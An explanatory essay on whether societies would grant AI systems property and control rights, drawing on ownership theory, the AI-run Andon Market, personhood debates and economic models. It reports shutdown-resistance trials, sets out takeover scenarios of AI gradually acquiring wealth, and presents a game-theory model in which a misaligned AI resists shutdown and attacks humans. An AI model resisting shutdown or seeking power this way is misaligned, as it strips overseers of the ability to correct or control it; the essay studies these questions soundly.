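# Would human society prevent AI systems from gaining rights of control?

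## What does it mean to give an AI system rights of control?

A right of control is a legally protected power to decide how to use an asset or run a company or institution. People hold such rights, and so do companies, states and churches, which exercise them through people. AI systems now make many of the decisions that these rights protect, such as ordering goods, setting prices, trading shares and hiring staff. People disagree about whether societies will ever let AI systems hold the rights themselves. Some expect people to refuse, however capable the systems become, for fear of losing control to machines. Others expect this resistance to weaken gradually because it would be profitable to let machines own property, enter contracts and make decisions.

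Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that sells candles, books, art prints and games, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to an AI agent called Luna, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as email or a bank account.) Luna runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the agent chose the shop's products, prices and opening hours, created its branding, found an artist to paint a mural and recruited the employees. The shop's website advertises it as the city's first AI-owned retail store, and Luna signs there as "Owner".

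Luna may sell individual items, such as candles, for as long as Andon Labs lets it. Andon Labs holds the lease, put up the money and employs the staff, so the company decides whether to close the shop or sell all the stock to a liquidator. It could also switch Luna off at any time and install a different model, and Luna would have no contract to enforce and no standing in any court. The website is therefore wrong in law, because Luna owns nothing, even though it makes many of the decisions.

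### Ownership and the residual right

Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a bundle of rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, take the income from it, and transfer it by sale or gift. Different people can hold different rights in the bundle. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) mentions a firm that runs a machine every day but cannot sell it without the consent of the lender who took it as collateral. Luna has much of the right to use Andon Market and some say over transfer, since it sells the goods, but it has no right to the income.

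If different people can hold different rights in the bundle, it is not obvious who "the owner" is. Grossman and Hart treat the residual control right, the power to decide whatever a contract or a law has left open, as the core of ownership. A contract can hand over specific rights, such as a week's use of a machine, but it can't cover every decision, because some are impossible to foresee or describe in advance. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book does well and the publisher wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

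*An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* defines control as the owner's right to use an asset in any way that no earlier contract, custom or law rules out. Law is on that list because a legislature can limit what an owner may decide without taking the property away. It can also bar certain kinds of holders from owning the property at all. Restrictions on AI systems could take either form.

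In the economists' model, the residual right affects behaviour from the first day, not only in rare accidents. The publisher and the printer will probably agree on the second run, since both gain from it. But the printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets more of the gain. Both foresee this, and it affects how much effort they put in beforehand. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore 1990) gives the example of a chef on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, a tycoon, but only on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef never learns. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and gets no share, so the chef gets 120 and learns. Only the ownership of the yacht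 differs between the two cases, though the numbers depend on assuming equal splits and no long-term contracts.

Hart and Moore also narrow the residual right to one power, excluding others from the asset. An employer who owns the workplace can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the business, whereas a customer who dislikes the same worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. This gives the word "Owner" on the website a definite meaning. Andon Labs can currently remove Luna and keep the shop, the lease, the stock and the staff. If Luna really owned Andon Market, Andon Labs could only stop doing business with it. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared Luna to a chief executive, which is more accurate because a chief executive makes nearly every decision but the board can replace them.

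Two criticisms of this theory matter for AI systems. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, although modern firms own nearly all the equipment their employees use. If a company owns an asset, we still need to know who controls the company. Grossman and Hart's short answer is that shareholders do, and delegate that control to a board. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that the theory assumes the law enforces residual rights perfectly. Enforcement costs money, and people other than the owner can capture some of an asset's many features.

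The legal vocabulary therefore obscures the distinction between formal control, which is the legal right to decide, and actual control, which is the power to determine the decision in fact, whoever holds that right. Economists have modelled this as a gap between formal and real authority. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, the agent Luna reported that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged art consignments and changed staff schedules before any human approved, and had turned to a human "Board" when a checkout tool broke.

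### Who can hold a right

An AI system would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, to own anything in its own name. Lawyers recognise two kinds of legal person. Natural persons are human beings, who have legal personality because they are human. Juristic persons are other entities, such as companies, to which the law gives legal personality. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020), legal personality typically gives a company the capacity to sue and be sued, make contracts, take on debt, own property and commit crimes.

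An entity either has legal personality or lacks it, but as Chesterman points out, the rights and duties that come with it vary enormously. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it, and Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights without duties. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could create a category for AI systems, but that the usual arguments fail to show that they should. Legal personality also need not go together with decision-making. The river has rights but can't make decisions, so humans must speak for it, whereas Luna makes decisions but has no rights.

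Some proposals would give AI systems only duties, so that there is someone to blame when a machine does damage. But courts usually order a liable defendant to pay, and a defendant that cannot own property cannot pay. Chesterman considers a central fund that pays instead, and observes that the "personality" would then be a formality on top of an insurance scheme. A real duty to compensate therefore requires letting the AI system own property, which raises the question of who decides how to use it.

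### Five steps from tool to owner

"Rights for AI" can mean anything from letting a program make trades to letting a machine have its own bank balance. The possibilities are easier to understand when ordered by how much control they give the AI system.

1. A tool. A person consults the system and takes the decision. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Chesterman reports that under Hong Kong law the appointment had no effect, and that the managing partner later conceded that the firm merely treated Vital as an observer. For all the publicity, Vital stayed on this step.

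2. An agent acting under delegated authority. The system itself takes decisions that bind someone else. High-frequency trading has worked like this for years: algorithms conclude agreements with other algorithms, and the contracts belong to the people and firms behind them.

3. An AI-run company with a responsible human. AI systems make the company's ordinary decisions, while an identifiable person or a human-run firm owns the business or answers for it. Andon Labs has gone on from the shop to cafés. When one of them needed a barista, a lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). Human directors may delegate on this scale, but most company law does not let them shed the final responsibility.

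4. An AI-run company with no responsible human. The company is a juristic person and owns the assets; AI systems decide for it, and nobody stands behind them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that gaps in American business law already permit this. A person sets up a limited liability company, adds an AI system as a member and resigns. Chesterman calls the reading "somewhat tortured".

5. An AI system that owns in its own name. No company stands between the machine and the property. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, chiefly so that they could make good the damage they cause.

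How to classify Andon Market depends on what counts as the company. The shop by itself looks like an AI-run company with a responsible human. On a stricter count, the company is Andon Labs, which signed the lease and has human founders in charge, and Luna is an agent with unusually wide authority. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the start-up's investor Y Combinator, gives the founders' further aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". That aim leaves the legal position open, because a company can remove every human from its daily decisions and still have a human owner whom a court can pursue.

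The move from a responsible human to none may be the hardest to see from outside. A customer would notice no change in the shop, and the same agent could go on ordering the same candles, but there would no longer be a person who could close the business, replace the agent or pay for the harm. A personhood ban, a law declaring that an AI system cannot have legal personality, clearly blocks only the top step. Depending on how it is drafted, it may also cover a company that has its own legal personality but no people in it.

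Political rights such as voting go further than economic rights. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers owning property, making contracts and suing, from "thick" personhood, which adds the vote and free speech. The distinction isn't strict, since American companies already have some constitutional protections. Still, a society could let AI systems own property without letting them vote, and most of the economic argument is about property.

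### Three premises and a test

The claim that human society would prevent AI systems from gaining rights of control depends on three premises, all of which must be true.

People will fear losing control to AI systems. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered American voters in which 77% said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The margin is large, but respondents gave up nothing by answering this way. The premise would be false if people came to see AI systems that own property as they see companies, as a normal and mostly dull part of commercial life. It would also be false if their worries about AI were about something that a ban on AI ownership of property wouldn't relieve, such as losing jobs.

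This premise is that people will be able to turn their fear into restrictions. Fear expressed in an opinion poll has no legal force by itself. The premise would be false if legislatures ignored the public, if the firms that profit from AI systems blocked the bills, or if the resulting laws failed to cover what people feared. For example, a law might prohibit electronic persons while ordinary business law still allowed companies with no human in charge to multiply.

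The premise is that the restrictions will hold under economic pressure, meaning the profit, revenue or military advantage that a person, company or state gives up by keeping them. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Brakel opposes legal personhood for AI systems but sets out the practical argument for it, which is that companies became legal persons because it was useful, and personhood for AI systems that do the work of companies could be useful in the same way. The premise is false if governments repeal the restrictions, stop enforcing them or don't prevent businesses from getting around them once they become expensive.

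An argument that depends on three premises is weaker than it feels. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 51%. They are probably not independent, because a very frightened public is more likely both to pass a law and to keep it, and this raises the figure somewhat. The answer may also differ between rights of control. A society might refuse for a century to let an AI system own a house in its own name, yet let AI systems run companies within a decade.

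Of the three, the last is the hardest to judge from statements of intent, so the evidence has to come from restrictions that people have actually tried to keep. A restriction holds if it is still in force and people still obey it in practice once obeying it means giving up something they want. A statute that everyone ignores has not held, even if no one has repealed it. Whether people had to give something up matters most, because a ban on something nobody wants to do can last for centuries without showing whether people would keep a restriction they wanted to break.

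Andon Labs has its own restriction, quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026): "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." The company applied it in August 2026, after a worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Its agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as Stan reports. The company gave up very little by following its rule, because the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, it has yet to make a profit, and by their own account a human manager would have acted much sooner than Luna did. A stronger test would be a chain of shops with thin margins, competing against a rival whose agents dismiss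 people without asking anyone.

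## Why might societies refuse AI systems property and control?

The idea that people should refuse machines power is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and that people were helping by copying the better designs, so humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. He argued that if people could no longer live without machines, their servitude had already begun.

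Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that acts on the proposal. A scholar convinces the Erewhonians that machines will come to rule them. After years of arguing over the cutoff, they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country. The book is satire, so it isn't evidence of how real societies behave. But Butler saw that such a ban is hard mainly because people who have come to depend on machines would have to give up so much.

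The British mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and people should then expect them to take control. He also expected opposition, which he attributed to religious intolerance and to intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs. Neither Turing nor Butler discussed property, but opponents of AI personhood in 2026 fear that people will hand over control themselves by giving machines the legal rights that companies have, including the right to own property.

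### Nobody to punish

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI systems. He repeated the case in the *Financial Times* in June, in response to an Argentine bill to allow companies without humans. He argued there that legal personhood would give an AI system a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* quotes a statement in which he includes bank accounts and donations among the things this key would open.

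The argument depends on AI-run companies being good at making money and on money buying political influence. Both seem likely, at least where companies are already allowed to lobby and donate. Harari's more distinctive premise is that nothing would restrain these companies, because a machine doesn't fear prison as a human executive does. La Nación (2026) quotes him as adding that AI corporations would become experts in legal loopholes and in regulatory arbitrage, the practice of doing business wherever the rules are loosest.

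President Milei replied that legal personhood would make the companies easier to govern, because authorities could monitor them, fine them, disable them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Some of these powers would work even on an AI system that doesn't fear punishment. Brakel doubts that anyone knows whether a fine would deter an AI system, but a company without money can't do much. Officials would still have to find the assets and act before the company moved them.

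Banning AI legal personhood doesn't by itself ensure that there is a human to punish. In the post *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a specialist in legal identity asks what Harari's alternative is. If an AI system does damage and no human is legally responsible for it, refusing it legal personality leaves the victim with no one to sue. Harari's argument therefore supports requiring a human to be legally responsible for every AI-run company more directly than it supports a personhood ban alone.

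Harari's historical example is also weak evidence that a company with no humans in it would govern worse than one run by people. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the ancestor of the modern corporation, and Harari pointed to Batavia, now Jakarta, where the company governed people for its own enrichment. He warned that a country could become an "AI-state" in the same way. But humans ran the Dutch East India Company at every level, and the threat of prison did not protect the people of Java. Batavia is a good argument against letting any company govern a territory.

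### A rival with rights

In a September 2026 essay, Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues that a system far more intelligent than people would, if it had rights, compete with them for computing power and demand more and more autonomy. He criticises the way Anthropic trains its model Claude. Anthropic's "constitution", which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, treats the model's consciousness as uncertain and invites it to refuse instructions as a conscientious objector would. Suleyman thinks a model trained this way could come to put its own welfare above its developers' wishes.

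As evidence, he cites Palisade Research, a non-profit that ran more than 100,000 trials in which a model could interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Some models did so up to 97% of the time, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. The result matters for anyone who plans to rely on an off-switch, but it fits his explanation badly. Palisade's summary names Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which Anthropic made, and says the models interfered to finish a simple task. The models had no rights, and nothing in the result suggests they were defending their own welfare, so a machine can apparently resist control without believing that it deserves anything.

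Suleyman also insists that present AI systems are not conscious, though his argument about control doesn't depend on this. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that he would change his mind if new evidence appeared, but would then want everyone to stop development until they could design the consciousness out. So he would deny rights to unconscious machines and avoid building conscious ones. He has a commercial interest, since Microsoft is building its own superintelligence and says that humans will be able to control it.

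The argument that AI rights would lead to a loss of human control also assumes that courts would protect an AI system with rights from being switched off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) test this assumption against American law, supposing that some future system counts as a natural person with a right to continue existing. They conclude that officials could still legally suspend the system in almost every case that matters for safety, provided that they stored its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and current state, and reviewed the suspension regularly. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

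If they are right, the legal worry is smaller than Suleyman and Harari suppose, but the practical one remains. Even if a judge let officials suspend an AI system that owns a city's power stations, the officials might not dare to do it.

### From one right to the next

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, make the broadest case against AI personhood. They consider two reasons for making something a legal person: it deserves rights for its own sake, as humans do, or its rights are convenient for everyone else, as a company's are.

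Some argue that an AI system could deserve rights only if it were a single, lasting subject with good and bad experiences. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even a conscious AI would probably not be a single, lasting subject, because a frontier model runs as many instances at once and it is unclear which of them would be the person. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to treat Claude as a citizen, but it doesn't apply to Milei's companies, because an ordinary company can own property without having any experiences.

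They therefore need a different argument against machine-only companies. They say that almost any right starts a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. This argument depends on how one right would lead to the next. Rivers and temples have been legal persons for years without this leading to claims that they should vote. Companies have gained further rights over time, partly because they could pay lawyers to argue for them. An AI system that owned property could also pay lawyers, or do the legal work itself, so the slippery slope is more plausible for AI systems than for rivers.

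Only some rights would do much to help an AI system win others. A right to a hearing before deletion would help little, while property would help a great deal. Votes would be more dangerous still because, as Brakel points out, a developer can copy an AI system into millions of near-identical versions overnight, and each copy would bring a new vote. Copying would not multiply property in this way. A million copies of a system that owns one house would still own one house between them, so an AI system would have to earn its economic power.

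Some of these objections would last longer than others. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on legal personality, advises legal systems to deny it to AI systems only for now. Societies could drop objections based on the absence of consciousness, or on not knowing how to punish a machine, once someone finds an answer. If they refuse because they fear the machines' power, their reason for refusing becomes more urgent as the systems improve, but the economic pressure to give in also grows.

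### Property as a route to power

The Hill's opinion article *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025) warns that AI systems could gradually and quietly acquire property, contracts and financial assets until people could no longer easily challenge them. They could do this without escaping from anyone. Each asset would give them a residual control right, and so the power to exclude humans from it.

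How soon AI systems could own half of all wealth depends mostly on how much faster their wealth grows than human wealth. Suppose that AI systems start with 0.1% of all wealth, that human wealth grows by 3% a year, and that AI-owned wealth grows at a yearly rate of g. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of (1 + g)/1.03 each year. AI systems own half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(999) ÷ ln((1 + g)/1.03) years.

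| Yearly growth of AI-owned wealth | Years until it is 10% of the total | Years until it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | never | never |
| 5% | about 245 | about 359 |
| 10% | about 72 | about 105 |
| 30% | about 20 | about 30 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If AI systems began with 1% of all wealth instead of 0.1%, they would reach half in about 70 years at 10% growth, and in about 20 years at 30%. The share would also look harmless for most of the period. Starting from 0.1% and growing at 10%, AI systems would still own less than 3% after fifty years. If a society waited until the problem was visible, it would have much less time left to deal with it than had already passed, and many people would by then be working for AI systems or renting from them.

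AI-owned wealth could grow faster than human wealth because a machine could reinvest nearly everything it earns. It needs computing power and electricity, but it has no family to support, no retirement to save for and no heirs to divide the estate. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes humans and AI agents in the same terms, as entities that use up scarce resources and supply services to the economy. He considers how AI agents could gain control over resources both inside and outside the system of property rights. He also argues that, in the extreme case, an economy of AI agents could produce goods and use them itself, with no part for humans, which contradicts the common reassurance that machines will always need human customers.

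The calculation is only arithmetic, and its result could be wrong for several reasons. Unless the whole economy speeds up, growth of 30% a year can't continue once AI systems own a large part of it, because too few good investments would be left. Governments can also tax wealth. The calculation treats AI systems as one bloc, although they might compete with each other as fiercely as human companies do. And if humans own the companies that AI systems run, the same growth makes those humans rich instead. A ban on AI ownership would keep the wealth in human hands, but it wouldn't determine how widely humans share it.

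### Rulers who turn down a profit

People who fear losing control might still accept an innovation for its economic benefits. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models when they refuse. It seeks to explain why some nineteenth-century rulers obstructed railways and factories that would have enriched their countries and their own treasuries. The paper attributes this to the "political replacement effect", meaning that an innovation can make rulers more likely to lose power soon.

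The model is a game between a ruler and the citizens, which they repeat in every period:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology or institution. Adopting it costs nothing and raises output.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to overthrow the ruler. The cost tends to be lower after an innovation, because change enriches rival groups and unsettles the arrangements that kept the ruler safe.
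3. The citizens see the cost and decide whether to replace the ruler. A new ruler always adopts the technology, so the citizens have an extra reason to overthrow one who refused it.
4. Whoever is now in power collects taxes. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

Adoption therefore brings the ruler more revenue and more contented citizens, but reduces the ruler's advantage over rivals. In the model, adopting multiplies output by α and leaves the ruler with an advantage of μ, while refusing preserves a larger advantage, γμ. Under the model's assumptions about chance, a ruler who adopts stays in power with probability ½ + μ, and one who refuses stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), with both probabilities limited to the range from 0 to 1. The ruler refuses if the second probability is more than α times the first.

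These illustrative numbers are not from the article. The innovation raises output by 10%, so α is 1.1, and refusing it triples the ruler's advantage, so γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival if adopting | Survival if refusing | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| Moderate (0.15) | 65% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | refuses |
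| Very large (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals can't safely refuse a change, because the citizens would replace them with someone who allows it. A ruler whom no rival can threaten allows the change and takes the extra revenue, because it doesn't endanger their position. Rulers are most likely to block change at intermediate levels of political competition, where they can survive refusing it but not allowing it.

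Acemoglu and Robinson then add to their model income that comes with power and doesn't grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. The larger this income, the more a ruler has to lose, and the more likely the ruler is to refuse innovation. In this version, rulers can also eventually stop refusing. Rulers fall from time to time and their successors innovate, so technology improves anyway, and the gain from the next innovation may eventually outweigh the fixed rents.

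Losing power matters more here than losing money. A group that stays in power can tax those who gain from a change and compensate itself for its losses. British landowners accepted industrialisation although it hurt land values, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the landowners' secure hold on politics. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruler who is about to lose power, because the successors would have no reason to pay.

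### Railways in Russia and the Habsburg empire

The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials feared that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas, and the first line was built only after he died in 1835. In Russia, the government of Nicholas I (reigned 1825–1855) held industry back because it expected factories to concentrate discontented workers in the cities and railways to let them move about.

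Russia built at least two railway lines in those thirty years, not just one as Acemoglu and Robinson write. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and a much longer one to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered, opened in 1851. He slowed railway construction and kept railways under his control, but he did not ban them.

If the policy was the cause, it greatly slowed industrial growth in Austria-Hungary and Russia. On an index of industrial output per person where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany stood at 8 in 1800, Austria-Hungary at 7 and Russia at 6. By 1913 Germany had reached 85, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20.

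It took defeat in the Crimean War, and not lost output alone, to change Russia's policy. The next tsar, Alexander II, concluded that backwardness had left the country open to foreign attack, and he built railways, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. In the model, too, a threat of invasion makes blocking less attractive, because a ruler who refuses the technology may lose power to a foreign army instead. The old fear of industrialisation was still reasonable, as industrialisation brought unrest in the cities, and revolution came in 1905.

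Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative". One reason for caution is that they have no independent measure of how secure each ruler was and infer it from the same history the model is supposed to explain. Any ruler who accepted industry can therefore be classified afterwards as either very weak or very safe. Prussia's landowners opposed industry in the first half of the nineteenth century and accepted it after allying themselves with the industrialists. The model can describe their behavior before and after the alliance, but it doesn't predict when such an alliance will form.

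A simplified version shows the logic without the probabilities of revolt. Suppose rulers enjoy rents of 100, and an innovation would add 20 but carries a 25% risk of losing everything. Accepting it is worth 75% of 120, or 90, while refusing is worth 100, so they refuse. Now suppose that refusing carries a 15% risk of defeat by a rival who has the innovation, and that accepting removes this risk. Accepting is still worth 90, but refusing is now worth only 85, so they accept.

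The simplified model leaves out citizens and assumes that rulers care only about averages, but it shows when rulers would stop refusing AI systems property and control. Without a rival, they refuse until the gain exceeds about 33. If a rival poses a 10% risk of defeat, a gain of only 20 is enough to make them indifferent between refusing and agreeing.

### Do voters and owners resemble these rulers?

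A tsar could refuse a railway by himself, but in a democracy the decision belongs to governments that may lose the next election. In the model, rulers in that position always adopt the innovation. But the model's citizens want it, because it only makes them richer. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI should remain a tool. If voters expect AI systems that own property to take power away from them, electoral competition could favour the party that promises to refuse. Voters would then fear losing power, as some rulers do in the model, and the prediction that competition leads to adoption would no longer follow.

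Whether societies would refuse AI systems property and control depends on what they expect to lose. Voters who felt sure of keeping the power to tax would have little reason to block AI-owned companies, because they could let the companies grow rich and take a share. British landowners could have done the same with industry. Voters would have a reason to refuse if they thought rich AI systems would capture the legislature or move elsewhere before they could be taxed. Losing jobs to AI would hurt many voters badly, but on this theory it would be a reason to demand compensation rather than to refuse, as long as voters could still enforce it.

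Owners are in a different position, because no single owner decides for all of them. Suppose the ruler in the simplified example is replaced by a thousand firms, each worth 100. A firm that hands its decisions to AI systems gains 20 and adds 0.025 percentage points to the risk that every firm loses everything. If all of them do it, the risk is 25%, and each firm ends up with 90 on average, less than the 100 it would keep if all refused. But if the other 999 have handed over their decisions, the last firm can expect 90 if it does the same and only about 75 if it refuses. A firm also gains by handing over its decisions when no other firm has. A thousand owners with the same fears as the ruler would therefore all do it, unless a law bound them all to refuse.

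Owners like these might even lobby for such a law. But that assumes they share the danger, and AI systems with rights of control may benefit some people while harming others. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) objects that the rich have long used corporate personhood to collect privileges and avoid accountability, and that personhood for robots would give them another way to do so. Brakel describes how a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things go wrong. Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, expects companies to blame the AI, according to Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos puede ser catastrófico*.

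In the simplified figures, a firm that collects the 20 while strangers bear the 25% risk has no reason to refuse AI systems control, however much those strangers could lose. It would grant control even without pressure from rivals, and more evidence of the danger wouldn't change its decision. The people who bear the risk would have to stop it, which they can do only if they have more influence over the law than the firm does.

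The public may not be united either. *AI rights will divide us*, an essay on the politics of digital sentience, expects some people to form strong emotional bonds with human-like AI systems and demand rights for them, while others find those rights too costly or risky. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will all soon push for legal personhood. Unlike Francis I, who had only to convince himself, an electorate would have to keep refusing while some of its members campaigned for AI rights.

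## Why might people grant AI systems property and contract rights anyway?

Some people want AI systems to own property because they think it would benefit humans. They argue that an AI system with property has less reason to fight people, that people it harms can sue it, and that it may work better if it can keep some of what it earns. These arguments don't depend on the systems being conscious or deserving anything. Even if they are good reasons to grant AI systems these rights, it doesn't follow that people will.

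### A game between humans and an AI system

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give the most detailed version of the safety argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider future AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. These systems can also anticipate what others will do, and are powerful enough that they might win or lose a fight with humans.

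Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that built it, and the company has a strong reason to switch it off. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The system can't pursue its goals after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable governments, since they would side with the company.

In the model, humans and the AI system each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. A human attack means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side would try to make the effects of its attack permanent, because a surviving enemy could retaliate.

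| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Suppose humans and an AI system can each attack or stay peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AI system gets a payoff of 3,000 by staying peaceful too and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by staying peaceful and 1,000 by attacking. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI system with penalties doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

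Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are illustrative and that only the relationship between them matters. But that relationship is also an assumption. If war did so much damage that attacking a peaceful opponent was worth only 2,500, neither side would want to break a peace. They accept that other games are possible, and choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the same problem, finds almost no other formal models of conflict between humans and AI systems, so there is little to compare theirs with.

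### Why a ban on switching AI off would not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give the AI system a right not to be switched off, deleted or retrained. Its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a system that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The system then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

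This peace is strange because it depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI system. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The peace is also fragile. The AI system must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. In the original game they have 5,000. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth only 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides.

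The AI system would also have little reason to believe the promise. Humans lose whatever the right gives the system, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right later. They would be more tempted if they expected the system to become stronger, because attacking now would be safer for them than waiting. A system that foresaw this would attack first.

### Peace through ordinary contracts

Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and an AI system. For example, the system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. The two sides can't simply rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it.

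Salib and Goldstein model each exchange as a smaller prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, so the parties expect cheating, don't trade and get 1 each. If the seller can sue, a buyer who cheats gets only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

For this to work, the AI system would need the right to make contracts, to own what it receives, and to sue anyone who damages it or its property. If it couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate the payment. If it couldn't sue over damage, a human could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad offer.

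Humans and AI systems can keep trading, whereas a fight happens only once. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Unlike a right not to be switched off, a contract benefits both sides, so humans have a reason to keep their promise.

The figure of 1,667 depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it earned by trading beforehand. A system that had already earned 4,800 would therefore gain only 200 by attacking. But if the system could keep its earnings, an attack would add 5,000, and the system would have to compare that with the value of future trade alone.

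Future trade may be worth less than 5,000 even if it never ends. Let δ be the present value of a gain of 1 in the next round. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

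With one exchange a day, the threshold corresponds to discounting the future by about 20% a year. A 20% yearly chance that trade will stop for some other reason has the same effect. Larger gains from each exchange would make peace easier to sustain. In the appendix to their article, each exchange brings 4 and an attack only 10, so δ needs to be only about 0.6. The case for peace therefore depends on how valuable humans remain as trading partners and for how long.

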